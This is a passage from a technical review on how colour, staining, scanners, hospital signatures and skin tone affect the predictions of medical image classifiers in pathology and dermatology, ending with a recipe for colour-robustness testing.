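Colour predicted the tissue type just as well before the correction, so the faulty correction cannot have created most of the link. None of the six normalisation methods removed it either. Fat and background stayed distinct under all six, which fits the biological explanation, because fat looks pale and bare glass is nearly empty however a laboratory stains the slide. The histogram's weak results on muscle and connective tissue also fit, because eosin turns both pink. However, the uncorrected images still contain any differences between the laboratories and scanners that produced them, and these could also contribute to the link.

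These classifiers get much of their information from brightness. Statistics from the greyscale images, which contain no hue or saturation, still gave 60.4 per cent. A colour-only score therefore overstates how much the label depends on chromaticity, and comparing it with a greyscale score is an easy way to measure by how much.

The network trained on greyscale images did almost as well as the one trained on colour images, so colour was hardly necessary for this task. A network trained on colour images may still rely on colour, as Burgert and colleagues found for most of their medical networks.

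Ignatov and Malivenko tested this reliance by shifting the hue of the test images. A shift of 20 units lowered the accuracy of DeepCMorph, a large network designed to learn the shapes of cells, from 97.0 per cent to 91.3 or 92.7 per cent, depending on the direction. The accuracy of their own much smaller EfficientNet-B0 fell from 97.7 per cent to 95.7 or 96.4 per cent. They attribute the difference to DeepCMorph's size, but they had trained the smaller network with random colour changes, which could also explain its smaller loss. Both losses were small for a dataset where colour alone can identify four images in five, so how well colour predicts a label is a poor guide to how much a particular network depends on it.

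The role of compression is harder to judge. When Ignatov and Malivenko compressed the test images heavily, DeepCMorph lost 8.9 points and EfficientNet-B0 only 1.7, but compression also destroys real detail. Rodrigues and colleagues filtered out fine detail, where most compression damage lies, and found that a classifier using measurements of image quality generally kept its accuracy. They conclude that compression alone does not explain why networks classify fat and background so easily. But their classifier used only the measurements, not the images, so a neural network could still be using compression marks that the measurements miss.

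Testing on the 50 patients could not reveal any of these faults, because their images went through similar processing. *STARC-9* (2025), which introduces a newer bowel-tissue collection, reports that models trained on NCT-CRC-HE-100K scored below 90 per cent on independent images from Stanford. The drop has many possible causes besides colour. A better test of the biological explanation would compare cancerous and healthy areas on the same slide, since they share the dye, the scanner and the file processing.

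### Coloured stickers beside the lesion

A classifier can also use a coloured object as a shortcut. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied the coloured patches that appear next to some lesions in the ISIC archive. In the images they downloaded, patches appeared in 46 per cent of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. They trained a VGG16 network on these images and then pasted patches into pictures of malignant lesions, leaving the lesion uncovered. The network then classified as benign 69.5 per cent of the malignant lesions it had previously classified correctly.

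Nauta and colleagues also painted over the patches in the training images with artificial skin and retrained the network. Pasting patches onto images of malignant lesions that the retrained network had classified correctly still changed its prediction to benign in 33.5 per cent of cases, perhaps because its training images had contained no such objects.

A patch is easier to deal with than a colour cast, because a person can see it and crop it out. Patches still complicate the use of colour-only classifiers on skin images. A bright patch in the corner changes an image's average colour and increases the spread of its saturation values, so colour statistics could predict a benign label in this archive even if every photograph had perfect white balance.

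## Do stain and scanner colours change predictions on tissue slides?

Stain and scanner colours change predictions on tissue slides, but AUC often doesn't show these changes because it depends only on how the scores rank patients.

Experiments on tissue slides are better controlled than those on skin because researchers can change the colour while keeping the disease the same. They can run one slide through several scanners, or send neighbouring slices of one tumour to different hospitals for staining.

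### How a slide gets its colour

A laboratory preserves the tissue, cuts it into slices about 4 thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains them with haematoxylin and eosin. Each step affects the colour. Haematoxylin comes in several recipes, such as Harris and Gill, which give different shades. A longer soak darkens the nuclei, a thicker slice holds more dye, and dye varies slightly between batches. A slide scanner then images the stained slice through a microscope, with its own lamp, sensor, colour processing and file compression.

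### Separating the two dyes

A layer of dye lets through a fixed fraction of the light that reaches it. If one layer passes 60 per cent, two layers pass 60 per cent of 60 per cent, or 36 per cent. The Beer–Lambert law uses a logarithm to turn this multiplication into addition:

OD = −log(I / I0)

I is the pixel's value in one colour channel, I0 is the value for clear glass (usually 255), and OD is the optical density. Clear glass has a density of 0, and doubling the dye doubles the density.

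Each dye absorbs red, green and blue in its own proportions, which form its stain vector. The densities of a pixel that contains both dyes are roughly

OD = i_H × s_H + i_E × s_E

where s_H and s_E are the stain vectors of haematoxylin and eosin, and i_H and i_E are their intensities. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models*, use this equation to change a slide's stain by program. They treat each pixel's three densities as a point in space, find the plane that best fits the points, and locate the two stain vectors in that plane. A third vector covers colours that neither dye explains.

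For example, the stain vectors might be (0.60, 0.70, 0.39) for haematoxylin and (0.30, 0.80, 0.52) for eosin. A purple pixel in a nucleus, stored as (124, 92, 140), has densities of (0.72, 1.02, 0.60) using natural logarithms. These equal 1.0 times the haematoxylin vector plus 0.4 times the eosin vector.

The program imitates a paler stain by lowering the intensities while keeping the vectors. Halving the haematoxylin gives densities of (0.42, 0.67, 0.40), which 255 × e^(−OD) converts to a pale purple, about (168, 130, 170). The program imitates another dye recipe by replacing the vectors and leaving the intensities unchanged. For example, a haematoxylin vector closer to eosin's, such as (0.45, 0.76, 0.47), turns the original pixel magenta, about (144, 87, 129).

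A white-balance error tints the clear glass on a slide as well as the tissue, because multiplying a channel by a gain g subtracts log g from every pixel's density. A change of dye leaves clear glass white, so the empty parts of a slide can help to distinguish a scanner's colour cast from a difference in staining.

### How did 306 models respond to four stains?

Schoenpflug and colleagues tested models that predict microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive DNA that occurs in some bowel cancers. Laboratories usually detect it with a genetic or protein test, but a network can estimate it from an ordinary H&E slide.

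Most of the models used a tissue foundation model, a large network trained on unlabelled slides to convert each small image tile into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers usually leave the foundation model unchanged and train a small classifier on the embeddings. Schoenpflug and colleagues trained 300 such classifiers without stain correction, 100 for each of three foundation models, and varied the starting weights, patients and hospitals. They also included six publicly available models.

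Each model classified test slides from 738 patients in their original colours and under four simulated stains. The settings for the simulations came from PLISM, a dataset of slices from the same tissue samples, prepared with 13 staining protocols and imaged on seven slide scanners. Two of the simulated stains changed the intensity of both dyes. The other two changed the angle between the stain vectors, to 5.0° for similar dye colours and 15.9° for distinct ones. These angles were realistic, since those on the original slides ranged from 5.1° to 23.6°.

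On the original slides, AUC ranged from 0.769 for the worst model to 0.911 for the best. Schoenpflug and colleagues then compared each model's highest and lowest AUC across the five versions and found differences of 0.007 to 0.079. Stain hardly affected the steadiest model, but it changed the least steady model's AUC by more than half the gap between the best and worst models on the original slides.

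The performance of more accurate models varied only slightly less across stains. The correlation between a model's AUC and the range of its AUC across stains was −0.28, so accuracy accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in that range. The abstract of the March 2026 preprint by Schoenpflug and colleagues gives the correlation as −0.22, but the preprint's main text and the published version both give −0.28.

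The table shows how each stain changed AUC. The top ten are the models with an AUC above 0.90 and a range below 0.03.

| Simulated stain | Models that did best with it | Median change, all models | Largest drop, all models | Median change, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low intensity | 30 | −0.005 | 0.045 | −0.005 |
| High intensity | 127 | +0.001 | 0.044 | +0.005 |
| Distinct dye colours | 51 | −0.001 | 0.032 | +0.002 |
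| Similar dye colours | 33 | −0.006 | 0.078 | −0.003 |

The other 65 models did best on the original slides. Strong staining helped most often, while pale staining and similar dye colours usually lowered performance slightly. This makes sense if the models depend on nuclei standing out from the pink tissue around them. But every stain was best for some models and lowered the performance of others by more than 0.03, so a laboratory can't assume that darker slides will suit its model.

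The gains for the top ten models may not hold for other patients, because Schoenpflug and colleagues chose these models using the same 738 patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the best model's AUC was 0.869 to 0.950.

The ranges may also understate the harm in a real laboratory. Each simulation gave every slide the same target intensity or the same stain vectors, so none of the AUCs measure how pale slides rank against dark ones. If dark staining raised every score by 0.1, the AUC within each simulation would not change, but in a laboratory with uneven staining, a dark slide without the instability could score higher than a pale slide with it.

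This is the most useful of the tissue experiments for isolating colour, because the program recolours the tissue without moving or blurring any cells, so differences in sharpness can't explain the results. The recolouring is less realistic for blood and dead tissue, whose colours the two dyes do not fully account for.

### Does the stain or the scanner cause more of the variation?

In PLISM, dye colour varied more with the stain than with the scanner, while intensity varied slightly more with the scanner. The angle between the stain vectors had an average standard deviation of 3.7° across staining protocols and 1.9° across scanners. For haematoxylin intensity, the average standard deviation was 0.47 across protocols and 0.56 across scanners.

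These figures come from the version published in August 2026. The March preprint contains the same numbers with protocols and scanners swapped. The published version is more plausible, because two scanners often differ in their tone curves. If a scanner stores light I as I^(1/γ), with both values scaled so that clear glass is 1, then

−log(I^(1/γ)) = (1/γ) × (−log I)

A different γ therefore multiplies all three densities by the same factor, which changes the intensities but not the angle. Changing the dye recipe does change the angle, because it changes the dye's colour.

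Results from hospital slides suggest that the scanner affects colour more than staining does. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut serial slices from 14 soft-tissue tumours and sent them to 30 British hospital laboratories. Each laboratory stained its slices by its usual method, and the team scanned all the slides on three scanners. In a plot of the stain vectors, the images grouped mainly by scanner, not by laboratory.

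The two results are compatible because the share of variation that comes from the stain depends on how different the chosen stains and scanners are. PLISM deliberately includes staining recipes that produce very similar or very distinct dye colours, while routine hospital protocols may be more alike.

PLISM can also exaggerate the effect of staining on a model. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) report how well foundation models match a tile to the same spot on another version of the slide. With H-Optimus-0, the correct tile was among the ten closest matches 74 per cent of the time when only the scanner changed and 33 per cent when only the stain changed. But a physical slice is normally stained only once, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that PLISM's different stains are on neighbouring slices,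 which do not contain exactly the same cells. Some of the failed matches may therefore reflect real differences in tissue.

Chai and colleagues also kept the type of scanner fixed and varied the hospital. They trained classifiers to distinguish the 14 tumour types on slides from one specialist hospital, then tested them on slides from 74 institutions. Average accuracy across the types fell from 94 to 84 per cent with the foundation model UNI-v2, and from 82 to 47 per cent with an ordinary ResNet-50. These losses can't be due to the scanner. Staining probably contributed, but the patients also differed, as did the methods of preserving and cutting the tissue.

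### What happens when several machines scan the same slide?

A patient can get a different result depending on the scanner, even when AUC barely changes. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 networks, 13 of them foundation models for tissue, on 384 breast-cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital, scanned on five machines. The classifiers, trained on other hospitals' slides, predicted tumour grade (how abnormal the cancer looks) and the status of three proteins that guide treatment (ER, PR and HER2).

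AUC stayed broadly similar across the machines. The exception was tumour grade, for which most models did worse on one scanner, a 20× device. To measure whether each patient kept the same predicted class, Thiringer and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the average rate at which predictions from two scanners agree for a patient, and P_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for the foundation model Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER.

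When one class is rare, a kappa of 0.4 between scanners can mean that many positive predictions change with the scanner. Only 8.8 per cent of the tumours with a known HER2 status were positive. If a classifier also labels 8.8 per cent of patients positive on each scanner, chance agreement is 84 per cent, and a kappa of 0.4 corresponds to 90 per cent actual agreement. Even so, about 55 per cent of the patients labelled positive on one scanner would be negative on another.

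Thiringer and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities for each slide between every pair of scanners. For most pairs, the probabilities were systematically higher on one scanner, at least over part of the range. Because of this calibration shift, a classifier with a fixed threshold will catch more cancers of a given type on that scanner but also raise more false alarms.

Two of the five scanners were the same Hamamatsu model and served as a control. Their images looked the same, and in the examples Thiringer and colleagues show, the predicted probabilities were nearly identical. Rescanning a slide therefore causes little of the disagreement.

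Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found similar instability in lung cancer. They scanned 323 specimens on six scanners and predicted mutations in the EGFR gene, which affect the choice of drug. For each of the 224 test specimens, they divided the standard deviation of its scores across the scanners by its mean score. The average ratio ranged from 0.32 to 0.45 across five foundation models.

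The scores are logits, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. A mean logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent. If a specimen has that mean and a standard deviation of 0.8, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.4, and one standard deviation either way takes the probability to 77 or 94 per cent. A mean close to 0 makes the ratio very large even when the scores hardly vary. The ratio also doesn't measure how many predictions changed class.

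### How much of the scanner effect is colour?

Scanners differ in sharpness, focus and compression as well as colour, and neither multi-scanner study fully separates these effects. Carloni and colleagues come closest, because they also scanned every specimen at half the magnification on one of the six scanner models, which removes detail but should leave colour largely unchanged. The variation between the two magnifications was 0.12 to 0.17, and the variation between scanners was about 2.5 to 3.5 times as large.

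Part of that gap arises because the standard deviation of six scores tends to exceed that of two, by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 depending on the formula. The remaining gap is large, so detail lost at lower magnification is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between scanners. Colour is the obvious candidate, but optical quality, noise and compression could also contribute.

Thiringer and colleagues converted all images to the same number of pixels per millimetre, but this did not make them equally sharp. They removed blurry tiles from the training slides but not from the multi-scanner slides, because the filter's effect on some of those slides varied considerably between scanners. Sharpness may explain why the 20× device did worse on tumour grade, which depends partly on how the nuclei look, but colour could also have contributed.

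The effect of changing scanners also depends on the task. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested networks trained to find dividing cells. Their average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cells and false alarms, was 0.683 when the training images came from the same scanner as the test images and 0.325 when they came from another. Networks have to recognise the fine structure of these small cells, so differences in sharpness may have contributed as much as colour.

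No foundation model is yet a safe choice for every scanner and task. Chai and colleagues trained classifiers on images of the same slides from each of three scanners, then tested them all on images from one scanner. CONCH-v1.5 did noticeably worse when the training images came from a different scanner, although it was among the steadiest models in tests by Thiringer and colleagues. The study by Chai and colleagues used only eight training slides per tumour type, so chance may have affected the result.

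Colour alone can matter, because the simulated stains changed AUC by up to 0.079 without altering the cells. It is still unknown how much of the disagreement between real scanners comes from colour. Recolouring one scanner's images to match another's and measuring the remaining disagreement would give a rough estimate.

### Can a model recognise the hospital?

Foundation models often encode which hospital a slide came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that the models grouped images more strongly by hospital than by tissue or cancer type. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), they tested ten models and could identify the hospital from the embeddings of nine with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy.

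Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, introduced a benchmark called PathoROB to measure this tendency. It covers 34 medical centres and 28 biological classes, such as tumour and normal tissue. The test finds each image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar embeddings, and calculates a robustness index:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

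SO counts neighbours with the same biological class from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours with another class from the same hospital. The index ignores neighbours that match in both respects or in neither. It is 1 if all the counted neighbours match only in class, and 0 if they all match only in hospital.

All 20 foundation models had deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports their scores, from an earlier version of the study, as 0.463 to 0.877. Results on some slides were much worse than the average. Li and colleagues report a score of 0.019 for Phikon-v2 on lymph node images from breast-cancer patients, which means about 52 neighbours with the wrong class from the same hospital for every neighbour with the right class from another. Their own model, HERO, scored highest of the seven they compared, at 0.836.

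Much of the hospital signature in the lymph-node images may come from the scanner. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted Phikon-v2's embeddings of these images, which came from five Dutch hospitals. Images from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model merged into one cluster, while images from the other two, which each used a different scanner, formed separate clusters. If local staining had dominated, the first three hospitals should have separated as well.

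A hospital's signature can include more than colour. Kömen and colleagues list differences in how hospitals take, prepare and cut samples as further causes. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that stain normalisation combined with a statistical correction of the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across hospitals. Some of the signature may therefore come from texture or tissue preparation, though normalisation can also leave colour differences behind.

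The signature becomes a shortcut when hospitals contribute different proportions of each diagnosis to the training data. If one hospital supplies 90 tumour images and 10 normal ones, and another supplies the reverse, a classifier that recognises only the hospital will be right 90 per cent of the time. If the proportions later reverse, it will be right 10 per cent of the time. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the classification errors in the study by De Jong and colleagues came from misleading similarities between images from the same hospital.

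Howard and colleagues addressed the problem in 2021 in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias*. It can easily arise in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection that many tissue models are trained on. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* notes that each of the collection's site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code reveals the diagnosis. A code can reveal more than the institution alone, because an institution that contributed two types of cancer has two codes. But if an institution contributed only one type, the colours of its slides can reveal the diagnosis just as the code does.

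A foundation model's robustness index also only partly predicts how a classifier built on it will respond to colour. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored 20 foundation models with a related measure and found similar rankings across three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90. But Virchow2, which has one of the highest robustness indices, was less robust than UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 in Schoenpflug and colleagues' simulated-stain test. One of the most stable classifiers in that test used CTransPath, a foundation model with a weaker robustness record, but was trained on data from more than 13,000 patients in 16 groups.

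## Can sensitivity to lighting be told apart from sensitivity to skin tone?

If a prediction changes when different machines scan the same slide, the tissue cannot be the cause. Skin tone is harder to study because researchers cannot photograph the same mole on a different skin tone. They have to compare different people, whose photographs may also differ in lighting, and a single photograph is usually not enough to separate lighting from skin tone.

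### Why one photograph is not enough

A patch of skin can look darker or warmer because it contains more melanin (the skin's brown pigment), because more blood is flowing near the surface, or because the exposure or white balance is wrong. A change in the light can also cancel a change in the skin's reflectance. *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (2022) gives the example of dark skin under a bright light, which can produce the same image as light skin under a dim one.

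The skin pixel in the earlier examples had linear values of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.22. Much darker skin, with values of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06 under the same lamp, would produce the same pixel if the lamp were 2.5 times as strong in red, 3 times in green and about 3.7 times in blue. A white ruler in the picture might reveal the difference, but many close-ups contain only skin.

This also makes it hard to measure skin tone from a photograph. A common measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), which is higher for lighter skin:

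ITA = (180 / π) × arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

In the CIELAB colour space, L* is lightness and b* runs from blue to yellow. The skin pixel has an ITA of about 43°, which falls in the "light" band used in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues, 2026). The wrong white balance from the earlier example lowers the ITA to 33° ("intermediate"), and halving the light lowers it to −9° ("brown").

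*Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ITA from dermoscopy images with readings from a colorimeter, an instrument that measures colour directly on the skin. Agreement was between 0.00 and 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though the team had calibrated the cameras' white balance with a white card at the start of the study. Agreement between repeated colorimeter readings was 0.98.

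The images contain more information about skin tone than these figures suggest. In *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing*, Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the colorimeter readings from the same collection. On patients left out of training, its agreement with the colorimeter was 0.94, compared with 0.44 and 0.58 for two simpler methods based on pixel colours. But all the images came from one centre, which used two cameras and four lighting modes. The network may have learned to recognise each set-up and correct for it, which would not help with photos from an unfamiliar phone.

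Correcting the white balance first can make the effects of lighting and skin tone harder to separate. Benčević and colleagues also trained a network to predict Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from I to VI based on how easily skin burns and tans. After an automatic white-balance correction, its predictions for the lightest and darkest types moved further towards the middle of the scale. The correction may have removed part of the skin tone as if it were a colour cast, as the grey-world method does in close-ups of skin.

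### Two routes to harm

In the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, darker skin around the lesion was the second most frequent difference between the altered clinical photographs, and it consistently shifted the classifiers' predictions towards malignancy. The researchers suggest two ways this could harm patients with dark skin.

A classifier may depend on skin tone directly, giving darker skin a higher malignancy score even in a perfectly lit photograph. Skin tone may also affect its accuracy indirectly. Camera makers have often tuned their products to render light skin well, so photographs of dark skin may have larger errors in exposure or colour. A classifier sensitive to those errors would then make more mistakes on dark skin, even if skin tone itself had no effect on its score.

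Skin tone can affect the same classifier both directly and indirectly, through the way the camera renders colour, and the two effects need different remedies. A camera that rendered every skin tone accurately would remove the indirect effect but not the direct one.

### Is a disparate impact of 0.684 evidence of bias?

Much of the research on skin tone compares a classifier's results between groups of patients. In *Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias*, Pope, Hassanuzzaman and colleagues (2024) used 3,623 dermoscopy images from the ISIC archive that were labelled with a Fitzpatrick type. They counted types I and II as light and types III and IV as dark. None of the images showed types V or VI, so the results don't cover the darkest skin.

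Pope and colleagues measured disparate impact, the share of dark-skin images that the network labels malignant divided by the same share for light skin. A common rule treats values below 0.80 as a sign of bias. The network scored 0.577 when trained on all the images, 83 per cent of which showed light skin. The researchers then discarded benign and light-skin images until both tones were equally common, and trained again on the roughly 500 that remained. The score rose to 0.684, still below the threshold. They conclude that imbalance in the data does not explain the bias and that the network learned features related to tone.

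Disparate impact takes no account of how many patients in each group have cancer. The paper's detailed results include that information:

| Data | Skin | Truly malignant | Predicted malignant | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | Light | 27% | 28% | 65% |
| All images | Dark | 14% | 16% | 56% |
| Balanced by tone | Light | 58% | 55% | 73% |
| Balanced by tone | Dark | 30% | 34% | 58% |

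Balancing the data equalised the number of images for each tone but not the share that showed cancer. A perfect classifier would therefore have a disparate impact of about 0.53 on either dataset and fail the 0.80 rule by more than the network did. The calculation of 0.684 also seems to be wrong, because it uses 38 malignant predictions for light skin while the table of results lists 42. With 42, the figure is 0.62.

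The share of cancers detected is better evidence of bias. It was lower for dark skin on both datasets, but the dark-skin test groups contained only 27 and 24 cancers, so chance could explain either gap.

The design does not rule out lighting either. The images came from hospitals in Buenos Aires, Sydney and New York, and the analysis did not control for camera or lighting, so the network could have used the colours of a hospital's images as a shortcut.

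### Does the contrast between lesion and skin matter more?

A classifier might also do worse on dark skin because a dark lesion stands out less there. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) tests this idea on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), the Stanford collection that supplied the audit's 282 extra test photographs. DDI contains 656 photographs of 78 diseases, with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, and covers all six Fitzpatrick skin types.

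For each photograph, the researchers picked three points on the lesion and three on normal skin nearby, averaged each set and calculated a contrast score. They used a formula from web design that measures how legible text is against its background:

contrast = (Y₁ + 0.05) / (Y₂ + 0.05)

Y₁ and Y₂ are the luminances of the lighter and darker colours, from 0 to 1. The researchers divided the photographs into high- and low-contrast groups at the median. Low contrast was about as common on light skin (56 per cent of types I and II) as on dark skin (55 per cent of types V and VI), so the score was not just another measure of skin tone.

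Three networks trained on ISIC images all had higher AUCs on the high-contrast photographs. The AUC gap between light and dark skin was large among low-contrast photographs and almost absent among high-contrast ones. This is evidence against a simple direct effect of skin tone, because if dark skin itself made a network more likely to predict disease, it should also have done so when the lesion was easy to see. However, AUC would not reveal a skin-tone effect that raised every score within a group equally.

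The contrast score depends partly on lighting. Multiplying all the light by the same factor would leave a pure ratio unchanged, but the 0.05 added in the formula makes the score fall as the light dims. For the skin and dark brown pixels in the earlier examples, contrast is about 4.1 in normal light and 3.0 in half the light. An underexposed photograph could therefore end up in the low-contrast group. When part of a picture was in shadow, the researchers chose lesion and skin points under similar light. This reduces errors from uneven lighting but doesn't correct the exposure or white balance of the whole photograph. Contrast also varies with the disease, so some high-contrast lesions may simply have been easier to diagnose.

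The researchers then trained the networks further on 80 per cent of the DDI photographs and tested them on the rest. The contrast gap in AUC shrank to between 0.001 and 0.020. They report that the skin-tone bias shrank too, but all three networks now did better on dark skin than on light, by 0.036 to 0.086. These figures are uncertain because each of the five random splits had only about 40 test photographs per tone group.

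### Can a model learn the separate causes of skin colour?

The generative model in *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* is a more direct attempt to separate the causes. One network compresses the colour of a photograph into a short code, and a second rebuilds the photograph from that code and a colourless version of the photograph. The code can hold very little information, so it mostly captures the overall colour, and the details come from the colourless version. Replacing the code recolours the photograph without moving the lesion.

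An ordinary greyscale conversion preserves how dark the skin looks. The second network could therefore get the darkness from the grey image, and changing the code did little to lighten or darken the skin. The researchers solved this by choosing a greyscale conversion at random for each image in every round of training, so that grey levels no longer reliably indicated skin darkness. A final step undoes colour changes in places the model reconstructed poorly, such as scars and ink marks.

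The model learned from dermatology photographs without labels for skin tone or lighting. To match changes in a photograph's code to their physical causes, the researchers took series of photographs in which they varied one factor at a time: blood flow (by changing the skin's temperature), the camera's white-balance setting, or the colour temperature of the lamp. The codes for each series formed a path. Moving another photograph's code along a parallel path imitates the same change in that photograph.

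These paths have known causes, which makes them more useful than a general "darker" or "pinker" setting. But there was no such series for melanin, so the paths do not include the comparison that matters most here. The model also can't determine why a new photograph looks the way it does, because dark skin in bright light and light skin in dim light produce identical codes if their pixels are identical.

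The researchers used the model to recolour training images for a ResNet-50 that classified lesions as benign or malignant. Matching the training colours to those of the test collection gave an accuracy of 77.2 per cent, and converting all images to one standard colour gave 76.4 per cent. Both results were well above those for unaltered training images. However, an earlier recolouring method had reached 76.1 per cent, and differences this small over ten training runs could be due to chance. The colour codes combine skin tone, blood flow and lighting, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them had been causing errors. Testing a finished classifier on images moved along the white-balance and blood-flow paths would be more informative, but the paper doesn't include this test.

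### What would separate the causes?

The most useful experiment would be to photograph each patient under several lights. Skin tone and diagnosis stay the same across the photographs, so neither can explain a change in the classifier's score. If the scores of patients with dark skin changed more than those of other patients, that would support the indirect route.

Weir and colleagues have already collected much of the necessary data. They recruited 64 people, with 10 to 12 of each Fitzpatrick skin type, and photographed their lesions and normal skin in four dermoscopy modes, with polarised or unpolarised light and with the lens touching the skin or held away from it. The images, about four of each patch of skin, are public as Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset*. Comparing the modes would not completely isolate the effect of colour, because polarised light also removes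 surface glare.

So far, Weir and colleagues have reported a classifier's scores for only one of the four modes. They tested the full winning model from the 2020 melanoma competition on 587 lesions presumed benign. Its average scores were higher on the two darkest skin shades in the study. This matches DeGrave and colleagues' earlier audit of a smaller copy of the model, which responded most strongly to darker surrounding skin.

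Room lighting is unlikely to explain the result, because the lens touched the skin and the instrument supplied the light. The result is therefore some of the better evidence for a direct effect of skin tone, but only 38 lesions were in the two darkest groups, and benign lesions on dark skin may be of different types from those on light skin. The camera could also have contributed. About half the patients were photographed with an iPod whose app set the exposure automatically, and the rest with a Canon camera at a fixed exposure. Analysing the Canon images separately would test whether automatic exposure explains the higher scores.

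A colour reference card in the picture helps separate the effect of lighting from skin tone because the card's true colours are known. Suppose a grey card should have linear values of 0.50 in the red, green and blue channels but appears as 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The light and white balance have together multiplied the channels by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, so dividing the skin's values by these numbers recovers its colour under neutral light. This works only on linear data. A finished JPEG is not linear, so it would need a card with many colours and a more complex correction.

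Measuring skin tone with an instrument gives a value that does not depend on the photograph. Some colorimeters also report separate indices for melanin and redness, which helps distinguish pigment from blood flow. The patient has to be present for the measurement, as *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* points out, so researchers cannot add it to old image archives.

Two instruments can also give different readings for the same skin. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices. Each gave consistent repeat readings, but one gave ITA values about 36° lower on average. The lower-reading device placed one person who reported very light skin in the "dark" band. If a study combined readings from both devices without converting between them, a difference between instruments could look like a difference in skin tone.

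Computer simulation avoids the measurement problem, because the researcher sets the amount of melanin. *S-SYNTH* (Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that renders artificial skin and lesions with adjustable skin colour and blood content. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) used it to vary only the lighting, and found that a common way of estimating skin tone from small patches of the image had large errors that depended on the light. Running a diagnostic classifier on the same lesion with every combination of melanin level and lighting would measure the effect of each and any interaction between them, although a classifier may respond differently to rendered skin than to photographs.

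Image generators that learn from photographs offer less control. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025), researchers prompted one for images of melanomas on each Fitzpatrick skin type, but the skin did not get steadily darker from type I to type VI.

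## How can a robustness test detect colour sensitivity?

A robustness test can detect colour sensitivity by changing only an image's colours and recording how the classifier's score and decision change. Photographing each patient under several lights would give stronger evidence, but it requires new patients and equipment. Anyone who can run the classifier can do most of the testing on existing images and keep the new photographs for a final check.

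### Check the dataset before training

A robustness test starts with removing near-duplicate images and keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a network can score well on a test image because it was trained on almost the same picture. Xu and colleagues found that networks trained on the Chilean ear photographs had higher AUCs on test images with a near-duplicate in the training set than on those without one. The average gap was 0.08, and grew to 0.26 when a mask hid most of the eardrum.

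A colour-only classifier, such as a logistic regression on the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel, can test whether colour predicts the diagnosis. The same kind of model can test whether colour predicts the camera or clinic. If colour predicts both, the next step is to repeat the diagnosis model separately within each clinic.

Suppose two clinics supply 1,000 images each. At the first, 80 per cent of the images show disease and the camera adds a warm tint. At the second, 20 per cent show disease and the camera adds a cool tint. The tint then identifies the clinic perfectly but is unrelated to disease within each clinic. A colour-only classifier would have an AUC of 0.80 across the whole dataset but 0.50 within each clinic. If the disease itself caused the colour difference, most of the AUC would remain within each clinic.

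As with the bowel images, a high score doesn't mean that a network will depend heavily on colour. A low score doesn't prove safety either, because averages over the whole image can hide a link that exists only in the skin around the lesion.

### Choose a colour change that matches the cause

To imitate a different lamp or a white-balance error, apply channel gains to linear values:

1. Divide the stored values by 255 and invert the sRGB curve.
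2. Multiply red and blue by the chosen gains.
3. Divide all three channels by one common factor, so that the image's average luminance (0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B) stays the same.
4. Cap values at 1 and note how many pixels this affects.
5. Reapply the sRGB curve and round to whole levels once, at the end.

The third step prevents a change in brightness from being mistaken for a change in colour. In the earlier example of wrongly balanced skin, the gains of 1.15 and 0.80 also raised the luminance by about 4 per cent.

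This recipe leaves out the camera's own colour styling, which Afifi and Brown's emulator includes. They have published its code. They also found that applying plain gains directly to stored values gave inadequate results, which is why the recipe's first step matters. The emulator takes its colour changes from photographs with similar colours, so the results may look wrong if its collection has few pictures that resemble a close-up of a lesion. Inspecting a sample by eye can help catch this.

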